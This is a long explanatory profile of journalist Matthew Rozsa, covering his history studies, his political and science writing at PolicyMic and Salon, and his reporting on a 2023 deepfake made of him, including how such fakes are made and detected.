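# Matthew Rozsa: from history graduate student to Salon staff writer on politics, science and AI

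## How did Matthew Rozsa move from studying history to writing for Salon?

Matthew Rozsa is an American journalist who trained as a historian, began publishing political opinion in national outlets in 2012 and joined the online magazine Salon in 2016. He was a staff writer there until 2025, by which time his coverage had shifted from politics towards science and climate change.

Rozsa began writing journalism while he was still studying history. He finished his master's degree in the same year that he found a national audience, and he wrote his early columns as a full-time doctoral student.

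### Degrees and an unfinished doctorate

Rozsa earned a bachelor's degree in history from Bard College, in New York State, in 2006 and a master's in history from Rutgers University's Newark campus in 2012. He then studied for a doctorate in history at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania but left without the degree.

Biographies of Rozsa, mostly from outlets that published him, differ on his time at Lehigh. The University of Rhode Island's *Matthew Rozsa* page, which dates from his time as a climate reporter, describes him as "currently a PhD student". NationofChange's *Matthew Rozsa* page lists him as "ABD", or "all but dissertation", meaning that he had met every requirement for the doctorate except the thesis. Both descriptions could be accurate, since an ABD student can remain enrolled for years. According to an older version of Salon's *Matthew Rozsa* page, current in early 2025, he left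 Lehigh as ABD because John Pettegrew, his adviser and mentor, had died. The newer version still mentions Bard and Rutgers but not Lehigh.

None of the four biographies gives a date for Rozsa's departure. The explanation for it comes from a single sentence in an author biography, and writers usually supply these biographies themselves. The explanation is plausible because a dissertation depends on a supervisor who knows the field and will vouch for the work, and a student who loses one at that stage may have to start again with someone else.

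### Grover Cleveland, in the thesis and after it

Rozsa wrote his master's thesis on Grover Cleveland's 1887 State of the Union, according to his biography at Reason, a libertarian magazine. Cleveland, a Democrat, was president from 1885 to 1889 and again from 1893 to 1897. The State of the Union, his annual message to Congress, was dated December 6 and concerned the problem of the federal government having too much money.

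Much of that money came from tariffs, or taxes on imported goods. By 1888 federal revenue was nearly 42 percent higher than federal spending. The surplus worried Cleveland because money held in the Treasury was out of circulation, as American Heritage's *1887 One Hundred Years Ago* (2025) explains. Most politicians, and most of the businessmen who profited from the tariff, wanted to shrink the surplus by cutting internal taxes, which applied to goods made and sold at home. Republicans also proposed raising protective tariffs, reasoning that a duty high enough to keep foreign goods out would bring in less revenue. Cleveland wanted lower tariffs, and he set a precedent by devoting the entire message to that subject.

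His case ran through prices. Cleveland, in *Third Annual Message (first term)*, called the tariff laws a "vicious, inequitable, and illogical source of unnecessary taxation". A duty, he reasoned, raises the price of an imported article by exactly the amount of the duty, and American manufacturers of the same article can then charge more as well. Suppose that a foreign coat costs $10 and the duty on it is $4. The importer has to charge $14, and an American coatmaker who would otherwise have had to match the $10 price can now ask for anything up to $14. On the foreign coat the extra $4 goes to the Treasury. On the American coat it goes to the manufacturer, and the customer pays in both cases. (Cleveland overstated the first step a little, since foreign sellers sometimes absorb part of a duty to keep their customers.)

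The historian Albert Bushnell Hart reprinted an extract from Cleveland's message as *A Condition, not a Theory*. He considered the message Cleveland's most famous and credited it with making tariff reform the issue of the 1888 election. Cleveland won the popular vote that year but lost the Electoral College to Benjamin Harrison.

Reason gives the subject of the thesis but not its argument. Rozsa's opinion of Cleveland is easy to find elsewhere, though, and may predate his time at Rutgers. In October 2006, American University's student newspaper, The Eagle, ran *The Liberal Nation...Grover Cleveland and the character of our government*, a column under the byline of Matt Rozsa, then a graduate student there. The biographies don't mention American University, so the identification is an inference, but the name, year and subject all fit. The columnist admired Cleveland for "bravely fighting for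 tariff reductions and fiscal restraint" and for holding to classical liberalism, the nineteenth-century creed of limited government and free trade.

But most of that column is about Hawaii, and so is much of *We Could Use a Man Like Grover Cleveland Again*, an essay Rozsa published in Reason more than 18 years later, in January 2025. He wrote it in response to Donald Trump's return to the White House, which made Trump the second president, after Cleveland, to serve two nonconsecutive terms. Trump was talking about acquiring Greenland and the Panama Canal and making Canada the 51st state. Rozsa held up Cleveland as a president who had resisted a similar temptation.

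The temptation was a treaty to annex Hawaii. Shortly before Cleveland's second term began in 1893, a group of mostly American residents overthrew Queen Liliuokalani and asked the United States for annexation. Sanford Dole led the group, and the US minister to Hawaii helped it. Cleveland sent a former congressman, James Blount, to investigate. Blount reported that the conspirators had acted by force and against the wishes of native Hawaiians, and Cleveland rejected the treaty.

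Both pieces tell this story and quote the same passage from Cleveland about "right and justice", but they differ on why he failed to put the queen back on her throne. In the 2006 version, Cleveland offers to restore her at once, but a hostile Congress blocks him. In the 2025 version, he will restore her only if she spares the Americans who had ruled in her place, and she answers that Hawaiian law requires the death penalty for treason. She later softens but still insists on some punishment, and Cleveland refers the matter to Congress, where it stays until his successor, William McKinley, annexes the islands. The 2025 version is better history because it shows that the two people on the side of justice could not agree on what justice required. However, Rozsa mistakenly writes that Richard Olney urged the condition as secretary of state. Olney was attorney general in 1893 and did not become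 secretary of state until 1895.

As an argument about Trump, the essay is strongest on Hawaii and on Cuba, where Cleveland resisted popular demands for war with Spain and McKinley later gave in to them. It is weaker on Venezuela. In 1895 Cleveland pressed Britain to accept arbitration of a boundary dispute there. Rozsa presents this as using strength to serve a principle, citing the Monroe Doctrine, the 1823 warning to European powers to keep out of the Americas. But during the dispute Olney, by then secretary of state, told the British that the United States was "practically sovereign on this continent". A defender of Trump's designs on Panama could quote that line in their support. Rozsa's distinction between standing on principle and seeking glory is reasonable, but Cleveland's record illustrates it less clearly than the essay suggests.

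The essay surprisingly doesn't mention tariffs, even though Rozsa had written a thesis on Cleveland's attack on them, Trump was promising to raise them, and Reason's readers could be expected to dislike them. Rozsa took up the subject two months later for the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank. *History Shows Tariffs Are Anti-Prosperity* (Rozsa, 2025) begins by observing that Trump's enthusiasm for tariffs was turning even left-wing critics of free trade, including Senator Bernie Sanders, against high duties. The institute's *Matthew Rozsa* page lists him as a contributing author and gives the paper's publication date as March 18, 2025.

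### PolicyMic

Rozsa got into national journalism through a guest editorial in a local newspaper, The Morning Call of Allentown, Pennsylvania. The piece, published on February 24, 2012, explained why young voters liked Ron Paul, a Texas congressman with libertarian views then seeking the Republican presidential nomination. Jake Horowitz, a co-founder of PolicyMic, saw it and asked whether the site could run it. PolicyMic, which later shortened its name to Mic, published news and opinion for young adults. Rozsa told this story in *Meet Matt Rozsa*, a late 2013 interview with PolicyMic staff member Caira Conner. He dated the invitation to February 2012, so if he remembered the month correctly, it came within days of the editorial.

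He became a regular columnist. Over five weeks in 2013, by his own count, he wrote about budget policy, food stamps, immigration reform, gay rights, the digital revolution, Senator Ted Cruz, horror movies, the 2012 election, anti-Semitism and the 150th anniversary of the Gettysburg Address. He also wrote some personal narratives. Rozsa told Conner that the variety made him a better writer, and that on his own small blog he would have had fewer readers and might have fallen into a rut. He could not have researched all ten subjects in depth in five weeks while studying full time for a doctorate, but he could draw on his knowledge of American history for each of them.

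Rozsa told Conner that one of the best ways to understand the present is to look at how people reacted to analogous situations in the past, because "human nature is constant" while political, social, economic and technological conditions change. He rejected the cliché that history repeats itself.

It is difficult to establish that two situations are "analogous". Even if human nature never changes, people react to their circumstances, which Rozsa agreed do change. A historian using this method therefore has to show that the situations are alike in the respects that matter, and avoid choosing a past case just because it suits the argument. Rozsa's first PolicyMic piece is an example of how he handled this.

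In *Ron Paul and Millennials*, Rozsa (2012) proposed that millennials supported Paul because they were rebelling against banality. Many of their generation had turned out four years earlier for Barack Obama, whose politics were very different, so a hidden libertarian streak could not fully explain Paul's appeal. In Rozsa's view, Obama had attracted them with an eloquence that recalled John F. Kennedy's, and Paul attracted them by attacking things that other politicians left alone, such as the Federal Reserve and the Drug Enforcement Administration. Rozsa thought the instinct was healthy but the hero-worship was dangerous, because young people whose schools had taught them little history or political theory might take Paul's ideas for the only serious ones available.

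He then turned to the 1952 election, when Robert Taft, one of Paul's political heroes, lost the Republican nomination to Dwight Eisenhower, a centrist whom Rozsa described as well versed in the philosopher Eric Hoffer. Eisenhower then faced Adlai Stevenson, a cerebral Democrat whose proposals influenced the next two presidents from his party. Voters could thus hear ideas like Paul's alongside intelligent alternatives. Rozsa wrote that 2012 had a candidate like Taft but none like Eisenhower or Stevenson, and that Paul's popularity showed that "a substantive debate isn't even taking place".

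The comparison between Taft and Paul holds for their ideas. Both distrusted federal power and foreign commitments, and Paul himself claimed to be Taft's political heir. Rozsa also said that the lack of debate was not evidence that Paul was right or wrong.

1952 is otherwise a poor match. Taft led the conservative wing of his party and came to the convention nearly level with Eisenhower in delegates, so his rivals had to answer him. Paul's rivals could afford to ignore him because, as Rozsa noted in his first sentence, he could not expand his base. That difference might explain the thin debate of 2012 even if the quality of politicians had not declined. Rozsa also compared the best of 1952 with what was ordinary in 2012. The Eisenhower campaign is remembered at least as much for "I Like Ike" and a pioneering series of short television advertisements as for anything about Eric Hoffer, and Rozsa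 did not examine what Paul's opponents were proposing. His passing comparison with Kennedy is also weak. He wrote that Kennedy's luster, like Obama's, faded in office and returned only with the assassination, but Kennedy's approval rating in Gallup's polls never fell below 56 percent.

The column also departs from the method Rozsa later described. He told Conner that he looked at how people had reacted to similar situations, but the editorial does not cover how voters in 1952, young or otherwise, reacted to Taft. It uses the year as a standard for judging 2012, not as evidence about human behavior. That is a legitimate use of history in an opinion piece, but it cannot support his opening prediction that Paul would do very well among millennials if he ran as a third-party candidate. Paul did not run as one, so the prediction went untested.

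Rozsa was open about his politics, and PolicyMic's readers knew him as a progressive. He told Conner that he was as active as he could be in the local Democratic Party and had managed a county council candidate's campaign. Many newsrooms would forbid a reporter to do such work, though opinion columnists generally have more freedom. He also told Conner that he tried to stay detached enough to keep his partisan biases from putting him on the wrong side of an issue, but that he probably failed more often than he would like to admit.

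### From columnist to staff writer

Before Salon hired him, Rozsa also worked as a freelancer. The University of Rhode Island lists his outlets as the internet culture site the Daily Dot, the men's site The Good Men Project, the cable network MSNBC and the business site Quartz. These outlets differ widely in subject and audience, which, like the range of his PolicyMic columns, suggests that he had not yet settled on a beat.

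He started at Salon in 2016, a presidential election year. NationofChange calls him a "breaking news writer" there, which was probably an early title, since later biographies describe him as covering science and climate. At PolicyMic he had been free to choose his subjects, from food stamps to horror movies, but a breaking news writer has to write quickly about whatever happened that day.

For years afterwards, his biographies included the line that his work had appeared "exclusively at Salon since 2016". This was no longer accurate by early 2025. Reason printed the line in its own biography of him, although it had published his essay on Cleveland.

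## What did Rozsa cover at Salon, and what came afterwards?

Rozsa began at Salon as a political reporter, moved to science and health during the COVID-19 pandemic, and was specializing in climate change by 2022.

### From impeachment to climate change

In January 2020 Rozsa was still covering the day's politics. On January 14 he wrote about whether Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader of the Senate, could dismiss the charges in Donald Trump's first impeachment without a proper trial. *Laurence Tribe* (Rozsa, 2020) drew on interviews with Tribe, a Harvard constitutional scholar who had urged House Democrats to withhold the charges until the Senate guaranteed an impartial trial. Tribe compared the Democrats to a prosecutor who learns that the jury foreman may let the accused decide how the trial runs. The news site AlterNet reprinted the article as *Constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe*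 (Rozsa, 2020), with an author note that still described Rozsa as "a breaking news writer".

About sixteen months later, his output looked very different. One page of his Salon archive shows the pictures from 15 articles. The page probably dates from spring 2021, because the pictures include Mtoto, a Stone Age child whose burial in Kenya archaeologists described that May, and Yamatosaurus, a dinosaur that paleontologists had named about a week earlier. Six of the pictures concern COVID-19, and most of the others concern animals, fossils or stars. Only one, of Abraham Lincoln and the television host Tucker Carlson, is plainly political. The pandemic is the most likely cause of the change, since it dominated breaking news for much of 2020.

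In June 2022 Rozsa held a fellowship from the University of Rhode Island's Metcalf Institute, which trains journalists to cover environmental science. The fellowship paid the full tuition for a short online course, which ran for eight afternoons of about four hours each, according to the institute's *24th Annual Science Immersion Workshop for Journalists*. The course covered how climate change affects the frequency and severity of floods, what floods do to communities and how communities adapt. The institute also aimed to teach reporters how scientists plan, fund and publish research, and how to explain scientific uncertainty to the public. Its *2022 Annual Workshop Fellows* page lists 16 participants, many of them environment reporters at local or regional outlets.

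Rozsa was interested in the subject before the course. His workshop profile described him as a Salon staff writer on science and health who was "recently specializing in climate change". It also mentioned a bi-weekly, research-based article on history, so he had kept his old field as a sideline.

The aggregator QOSHE provides a sample of his later work, listing 49 Salon articles from November 22, 2024, to the end of January 2025, though it may have missed some. Judging by their headlines and summaries, about 16 concern climate change, his largest subject, 13 concern space, and five concern plastics and other pollution. The rest range from a pig organ transplant to contagious urination in chimpanzees, and one compares the environmental impact of AI chatbots. By then he wrote about politics mostly in connection with science, in articles on Trump's "national energy emergency", a petition to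 revoke approval of the polio vaccine, and scientists who were thinking of leaving the country. Writing nearly five articles a week leaves little time for investigation, and many of the pieces report a single new study.

### Warnings about the 2020 election

Salon's biography of Rozsa says he "repeatedly warned" that Trump would refuse to concede the 2020 election. Two Salon articles from 2019 fit that description and are probably his.

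The earlier one, Salon's *Will Donald Trump step down if he loses re-election in 2020?*, appeared on May 6, 2019, eighteen months before the vote. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, had just told The New York Times that Democrats needed to win by a margin too large for Trump to challenge. Salon put her concern to two scholars, who both shared it. Allan Lichtman, a historian at American University, argued that Trump would do whatever he thought he could get away with, because he could not be shamed and did not care about the law. Tribe thought that people should take would-be dictators at their word, and pointed out that Trump had endorsed a suggestion by the evangelical leader Jerry Falwell Jr. that Trump was owed two extra years in office as compensation for the investigation into Russian interference in 2016.

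The second article, Salon's *So if Trump actually refuses to quit after losing the 2020 election* (2019), followed on June 23 and made a better argument. In 2016 Trump had said that he would accept the result "if I win". The article pointed out that this reasoning was circular, because the only proof of cheating Trump required was his own defeat. If so, he would claim fraud after any loss, however clean the election or wide the margin. That also counts against Pelosi's hope that a landslide would settle the matter.

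The June article drew on an earlier warning by Joshua Geltzer, a law professor at Georgetown, in a February CNN editorial. The Intercept (2019) had also published a similar warning on March 6.

Trump did refuse to accept defeat. In *How Donald Trump Tried to Overturn the 2020 Election*, the political scientist James Pfiffner (2022) counts ten steps, beginning with undermining public confidence before the vote. Trump then filed lawsuits without evidence, pressed state officials and the Justice Department to change the outcome, pressed Vice President Mike Pence to alter the electoral count, and incited a mob to invade the Capitol.

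The 2019 articles therefore predicted Trump's aim correctly, but mostly not his method. They described a president who stays in the White House after the courts have ruled against him, and Tribe wondered whether the army or a mass uprising would have to force him out. Trump instead tried to change the result before his term ended, and the violent crowd supported him. Geltzer came closest, because he saw that the people who cast and count the electoral votes might be a weak point. He proposed that electors, members of Congress and governors promise in advance to respect the result, and that military leaders affirm that they would owe Trump no loyalty once his term was over. In the event, the electors voted as expected, governors of both parties certified Joe Biden's victories in the contested states, and the military stayed out. But 147 Republican members of Congress voted to reject some of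 Biden's electors, even after the riot.

The June article also draws an analogy to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against school segregation. Chief Justice Earl Warren wanted a unanimous decision because segregationists would have used a single dissent to justify defiance. The author reasoned that Chief Justice John Roberts would need all nine votes against Trump for the same reason. But the aftermath of *Brown* weakens the case for unanimity as a safeguard, since Southern states resisted the unanimous ruling for more than a decade.

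Salon's *Trump is a historic loser* (2020), a third article probably also by Rozsa, compares Trump with the ten earlier presidents voted out of office. It appeared on December 30, 2020, a week before the attack on the Capitol. John Adams skipped his successor's inauguration and filled judgeships with his allies before he left. Herbert Hoover squabbled with Franklin Roosevelt's transition team. Jimmy Carter kept negotiating for the release of American hostages in Iran although he knew that Ronald Reagan would get the credit. Some were bitter, but none tried to stay in power. This is sounder history than Rozsa's 2012 comparison of Ron Paul with Robert Taft, because covering every defeated president leaves no room to pick a convenient one.

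The article was wrong that the Supreme Court had unanimously found Trump's fraud claims to be without merit. In the main case, which Texas brought against four other states, the court held only that Texas had no standing to sue, and it did not rule on fraud. The headline's claim that Trump "has refused to leave office" was also premature, since his term had three weeks to run. He left on January 20, 2021, without conceding that he had lost fairly. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz was therefore right, in a narrow sense, when he told Salon in June 2019 that no president would refuse to step down.

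### Jimmy Carter by email

Salon published Rozsa's best-known interview, with Carter, as *Under Trump, the government is worse than it has been before* (2018). It appeared on July 15, the 39th anniversary of Carter's "Crisis of Confidence" speech, which was the subject of Rozsa's undergraduate thesis at Bard. During the 1979 energy shortage, Carter canceled a planned address on energy and invited people from many walks of life to Camp David to advise him. In the speech that followed, he told Americans that they were losing faith in their government, in the future and in their ability to govern themselves.

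Rozsa sent Carter passages from the speech and asked about them. Carter replied that the crises of 1979 remained and that the country had since also suffered "a serious loss of faith in democracy." One passage described a Congress pulled apart by well-financed special interests, and Carter wrote that things were now much worse. The headline came from Carter's criticism of Trump for ignoring the truth, antagonizing allies and treating immigrants cruelly. Rozsa thought the speech mattered more than that remark, and most of the article is about the speech.

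Few other reporters would have built an interview around a close reading of a 39-year-old text, and Rozsa's knowledge of it gave Carter something specific to answer. The weakness is that nobody challenges Carter. His answers are short, and Rozsa prints no follow-up questions. The one question that he reproduces in full praises Carter's presidency and asks for advice. (Carter's advice was to never give up, and to adapt to changing times while keeping to unchanging principles.)

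Rozsa also defended the speech against its reputation as a political blunder. He noted that Carter's approval rating rose after it and fell only when Carter dismissed several members of his administration. That is accurate, but Rozsa exaggerated when he added that people had long forgotten the speech. The historian Kevin Mattson had published a book about it in 2009.

Carter died on December 29, 2024, and Rozsa published an article about him in Salon the next day. Rozsa discussed the interview on KQED, a San Francisco public radio station, in early 2025, according to an older Salon biography. He also appeared on Fox Business in 2019 and gave a talk at the Commonwealth Club of California in 2021 on QAnon, the conspiracy theory that Trump is fighting a secret ring of child abusers.

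### Biden and the founders

Rozsa's history article *How Joe Biden is like America's founding fathers*, published by Salon on July 3, 2022, made him a target for conservative media. Despite its headline, the article is mostly about failure. Rozsa drew on the scholar Frank Bourgin, who had argued that the early presidents held economic views that would now count as progressive. Thomas Jefferson wanted to spend the government's surplus on roads, canals and schools, and Alexander Hamilton, George Washington's treasury secretary, wanted to subsidize manufacturing. Neither got most of what he wanted. Biden's plans for health care, jobs and clean energy had stalled in the Senate, and Rozsa argued that he too might be remembered as a visionary whom his peers ignored. He added that Biden had nothing close to the founders' accomplishments.

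Fox News quoted the article at length without disputing any of its history, and pointed out that Biden's critics preferred to compare him to Carter. The Daily Wire's *Not A Joke* called Salon "far-left" and asked which of the three presidents was not like the others. In *Science Needs Dissent*, an interview for Reason, Rozsa (2025) recalled that the conservative writer Joe Silverstein had "skewered" him on Fox's website over the comparison and that the two had then become friends.

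There were better objections. Jefferson asked for a constitutional amendment because he doubted that the Constitution allowed such spending, so his own principles were an obstacle as well as Congress. He had also opposed Hamilton's subsidies, which makes it awkward to place the two men in a single tradition. The part about Biden was soon out of date. Rozsa wrote that Biden's climate policy had died in Congress, and blamed the Democratic senators Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema. Six weeks later, after both senators had voted for it, Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest investment in climate policy in American history.

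### The past in climate reporting

Rozsa used history differently when he wrote about science. On January 23, 2025, he reported in Salon on "sun stones" from Bornholm, a Danish island in the Baltic. Around 2900 BC, people there engraved hundreds of small stones, many with images of the sun, and buried them in ditches. In the journal *Antiquity*, Rune Iversen and other archaeologists linked the burials to a volcanic eruption that dimmed the sun at about the same time and would have damaged harvests. Traces of the cooling survive in ice cores and tree rings.

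In his summary, Rozsa described the stones as a possible sacrifice "to stop volcanic climate change". It makes sense to connect a Neolithic ritual to his beat in this way, because climate models can estimate how far crop yields will fall, but only evidence from the past can show how farming societies have behaved when their crops failed. The parallel with the present is limited, however. An eruption cools the planet for a few years, whereas carbon dioxide warms it for centuries, and the people of Bornholm could not have known the cause. Their motive is also a guess based largely on timing, so the summary's "may have been" suits the evidence better than the headline's "likely".

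Two months earlier, on November 24, 2024, he had written about how lidar, a way of mapping terrain with lasers, helped archaeologists study two medieval cities in the mountains of Uzbekistan. He was concerned that climate change could destroy such sites before anyone records them. Salon's science topic page also lists a similar piece, from about August 2023, on the Little Ice Age, a cool period that lasted roughly from the fourteenth century to the nineteenth. The period matters to a climate reporter because people who deny that humans are warming the planet often describe modern warming as a natural recovery from it.

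### Leaving Salon, and Jay Bhattacharya

Salon doesn't give the month or reason for Rozsa's departure in 2025. He was still publishing there at the end of January. By August 2, when Reason ran *Science Needs Dissent*, he was referring to the job in the past tense.

The Reason interview is with Jay Bhattacharya, whom Trump had appointed director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Rozsa had covered him much less warmly before. In October 2020 Bhattacharya, then a professor at Stanford, co-wrote the Great Barrington Declaration with two others. It opposed COVID-19 lockdowns and proposed "focused protection", under which the old and the vulnerable would shelter while everyone else lived normally. Salon asked Bhattacharya by email that year whether it was possible to identify and separate so many people. He replied that experts who thought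 it impossible lacked ideas because they had come to rely on lockdowns.

Rozsa quoted that exchange in Salon's *Why Elon Musk and right-wing pundits are cheering a doctor* (2022), a profile of Bhattacharya published after Twitter documents showed that the company had limited the reach of his posts. The profile is critical, but Rozsa cited research showing that school closures had harmed children and quoted the physician Monica Gandhi, who defended Bhattacharya's position on schools. He also quoted the epidemiologist Justin Lessler, who said that most of Bhattacharya's early arguments about the disease had proved wrong. Rozsa wrote that Bhattacharya's opinions on mRNA vaccines "might well be characterized as health misinformation". Part of his evidence was weak, because he inferred Bhattacharya's "tacit agreement" with the premise of a Florida vaccine panel from Bhattacharya's decision to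 join it. He also called Bhattacharya a virologist at one point, although the profile correctly describes him elsewhere as a professor of medicine, health policy and economics.

Bhattacharya responded after publication by asking Salon to replace the phrase "herd immunity" in one sentence, saying that the declaration's purpose was focused protection. Salon updated the article the same day. Bhattacharya did not answer Salon's other questions. Salon could have defended the original wording, since the declaration presents focused protection as the best way of "reaching herd immunity".

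By 2025 the two men were friends. They had written an essay together after the attempt to assassinate Trump in 2024, and Rozsa disclosed the friendship in the first sentence of the interview. He called himself a democratic socialist who opposed almost every major part of Trump's agenda, and said he needed intelligent people to tell him when he was wrong. He also said he had changed his mind about the backlash against the declaration's authors, and mentioned his research into how lockdowns had harmed disabled people.

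Much of the conversation is about how institutions should treat dissent. Bhattacharya said the people in power during the pandemic had refused to accept that anyone could disagree in good faith. He wanted a scientific culture that does not destroy people for being wrong, and cited Einstein's cosmological constant as a mistake that led to good physics. When NIH employees criticized his policies in a letter called the Bethesda Declaration, he said, he invited its leaders to a discussion and agreed to adopt some of their ideas.

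Speaking as an autistic person, Rozsa objected to cuts in autism research funding and to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s description of autism as an epidemic. Bhattacharya answered that the NIH was funding around 700 autism studies and that people on different parts of the spectrum need different kinds of help. He did not address the word "epidemic" or say whether funding had fallen. Rozsa also challenged him on research into the health effects of climate change. Bhattacharya said that the NIH should study how floods and air pollution affect health, but that the link between carbon dioxide and the climate was remote from its mission. One of his examples was a study of East Palestine, Ohio, where the disaster was a chemical spill from a derailed train. In March 2025, shortly before Bhattacharya took office, ProPublica had reported that the NIH would stop funding research on the health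 effects of climate change.

Rozsa did not challenge either answer. He had asked Bhattacharya harder questions in 2020, and in 2022 he had checked Bhattacharya's statements against studies and outside experts. The later interview quotes no one besides Bhattacharya. Rozsa did not explain which evidence had changed his mind, or return to the question of whether anyone could have shielded the vulnerable while the virus spread freely among everyone else. He also did not ask about mRNA vaccines, the subject of his sharpest criticism in 2022. Three days after the interview appeared, the NIH's parent department announced that it was winding down nearly $500 million in mRNA vaccine projects.

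## What has Rozsa reported and argued about artificial intelligence?

Artificial intelligence was a secondary subject for Rozsa, who wrote about it mainly in connection with politics or the climate. He wrote about it at length twice, in 2023 after someone made a fake video of him, and in 2025 when a Chinese chatbot raised hopes that AI could run on less electricity.

### An early item on Trump

Rozsa's earliest known item on artificial intelligence dates from the first months of 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. Salon lists it as "Trump wants artificial intelligence", between a report on the top patent recipients of 2018 and one on Google's decision in April 2019 to close its AI ethics council.

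The likely subject is *Executive Order 13859* of February 11, in which Trump (2019) called the United States the world leader in AI research and said that keeping the lead was vital to the country's economy and security. Axios' *On AI, Trump orders all hands on deck* (2019) noted that the president told agencies to prioritize AI but set aside no specific sum, although matching China's spending would be expensive. Rozsa was a breaking news writer at the time, so he probably treated the order as a story about Trump more than the technology.

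### The fake video

On February 28, 2023, Scott Adams, the cartoonist who created "Dilbert", tweeted a deepfake of Rozsa. A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not.

The day before, Saha (2023) reported in *In defending "Dilbert" cartoonist, Elon Musk calls media "racist against whites & Asians"* that hundreds of newspapers had dropped "Dilbert" after Adams made racist remarks on his YouTube show. The video, by an anonymous creator, showed Rozsa promoting an antisemitic version of the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory in which Jews plot to destroy the white race.

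Rozsa described the episode in *Deepfake videos are so convincing — and so easy to make*, published in Salon on April 15, 2023. He wrote that more than 50,000 of Adams's followers had seen the video before Twitter removed it. If that number came from Twitter's public counter, it measures views, not people. Even some of his closest friends believed at first that the video was real.

Most of the article consists of interviews with experts, but Rozsa also argued that ordinary people would soon face the same danger as politicians and celebrities, because making deepfakes no longer required an intelligence agency or a Hollywood studio. His other examples were Trump, Pope Francis, Elon Musk and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, who was shown in a fake video telling his soldiers to lay down their weapons. Rozsa defined deepfakes as altered videos, which is too narrow to cover his own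 examples. The best-known fakes of Trump and the pope that spring were still images, made from scratch with a text prompt.

### How deepfakes work

Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, explained the process to Rozsa. The creator collects thousands of pictures or clips of the target with different angles, lighting and expressions. The creator then uses them to train a deep neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, until it can produce new images of the same face.

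The next step depends on the kind of fake. In a face swap, the creator starts with real footage of somebody else. The network generates the target's face and fits it over the original one, matching its position, angle and lighting. In lip-syncing, the footage is of the target, and the program changes only the mouth and the voice so that the target appears to speak the creator's words. Either way, the creator may then have to blend the edges and correct the color.

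Lyu didn't explain how a network can give one person another's expression, but many face-swapping programs do it with an autoencoder. An encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short code that records things like the tilt of the head and the shape of the mouth, and a decoder turns the code back into a picture. The creator trains one encoder on both people but gives each person a separate decoder. When an actor frowns and looks left in a frame, the encoder reduces the frame to a code. The creator then runs that code through the target's decoder instead of the actor's, which produces a picture of the target frowning and looking left.

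Rozsa mistakenly wrote, outside any quotation, that full face swaps require generative adversarial networks, or GANs, and that image generators such as DALL-E and Midjourney are less sophisticated. In a GAN, one network produces images while a second classifies images as real or generated, and training them against each other improves both. But face swaps can be made without a GAN, and the new image generators were the more advanced technology. DALL-E 2 used diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, and OpenAI researchers had shown in 2021 that diffusion could produce better images than GANs. Readers could have concluded that the easy-to-use tools were inferior, when they were improving fastest.

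Sam Gregory, the executive director of the human rights group WITNESS, gave Rozsa a better explanation of why deepfakes had spread. Newer tools needed only one photograph or a short audio clip instead of thousands of images. Convincing face swaps in realistic scenes were still difficult, but almost anyone could match a person's lips to a soundtrack or make a still portrait talk.

The fake of Rozsa was probably of this simpler kind, since it carried the watermark of D-ID, a company whose software animates photographs. Its creator would have needed a picture of Rozsa, a sample of his voice and a script. The picture and voice sample would have been easy to find online because Rozsa appears on television and radio.

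### Can viewers spot them?

The two clues Rozsa identified were the faint watermark in a corner and the script, which had him call a Jewish place of worship a "church".

Rozsa suggested that creators leave such clues to avoid breaking the law. The watermark, the best evidence of the forgery, has a simpler possible explanation. D-ID, the company that supplied the tool, adds one to videos made on its cheaper plans.

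Shawn DuBravac, a technology writer and consultant, advised readers to trace a video to its origin, confirm it with other sources and look for oddities in the words and the picture. For example, lips may not match the sound, or a head may not separate cleanly from the background. For still images, Gregory listed distorted hands, waxy skin, impossible shadows and garbled logos. But DuBravac said most people cannot reliably detect a competent fake, and Gregory pointed out that people once looked for faces that didn't blink, until deepfakes began to blink.

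Later research supports their warnings more than their tips. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80 percent of the time. When asked whether a voice was artificial, listeners recognized the clones only about 60 percent of the time, not much better than chance.

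AI-generated faces are no easier to detect. Katie Gray and colleagues reported in late 2025 that people with ordinary face-recognition skills caught 31 percent of them, which is worse than guessing. Five minutes of training on typical flaws, such as strange hairlines and the wrong number of teeth, raised that to 51 percent. The faces came from a generator released in 2021, though, and newer ones make fewer of those errors.

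What happened with blinking has also happened with heartbeats. Some detection methods look for the tiny changes in skin color that a heartbeat causes, but Clemens Seibold and colleagues showed in 2025 that good deepfakes can now have these changes too, because they inherit them from the underlying footage.

Rozsa also called online detection tools "notoriously unreliable", and he was right. When Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues tested open-source detectors on fakes that circulated in 2024, the video detectors scored about half as well as they had on older test sets.

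DuBravac's first tip, to check the source, has held up best because it doesn't depend on flaws that programmers can fix. But it works only for people who have a reason to check. Rozsa's friends could ask him whether he had said those things. Most of Adams's followers had no easy way to find out, and some may not have wanted to.

### Who should carry the burden?

Rozsa and Gregory drew different conclusions from the weakness of detection. Rozsa wrote that the burden falls on journalists, who must do the legwork that software cannot. Gregory agreed that the media should keep people informed about what the technology can do, but he put the main responsibility on the companies that build the tools and distribute the results, since telling everyone to "stare at the pixels" would not work. He told Salon that these companies should watermark synthetic content and keep evidence of its origin attached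 as it spreads.

Gregory has the better argument, because a company can mark a file once, when creating it, while viewers would have to inspect every video they see. The fake of Rozsa also shows that a mark alone is not always enough, since it fooled people despite carrying D-ID's watermark.

Companies have done little of what Gregory asked. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with built-in information about its origin to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave users any indication that it was artificial. DuBravac had expected platforms to make users acknowledge that they had the right to the material they were manipulating. That happened, but the acknowledgment is fairly useless because users only have to tick a box. Consumer Reports found in 2025 that four of six voice-cloning companies had no technical means of confirming a speaker's consent.

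Even a prominent label may not be enough. In experiments published in 2026 by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing still influenced viewers after a warning that it was fake. For a person in Rozsa's position, quick removal is therefore at least as important as labeling.

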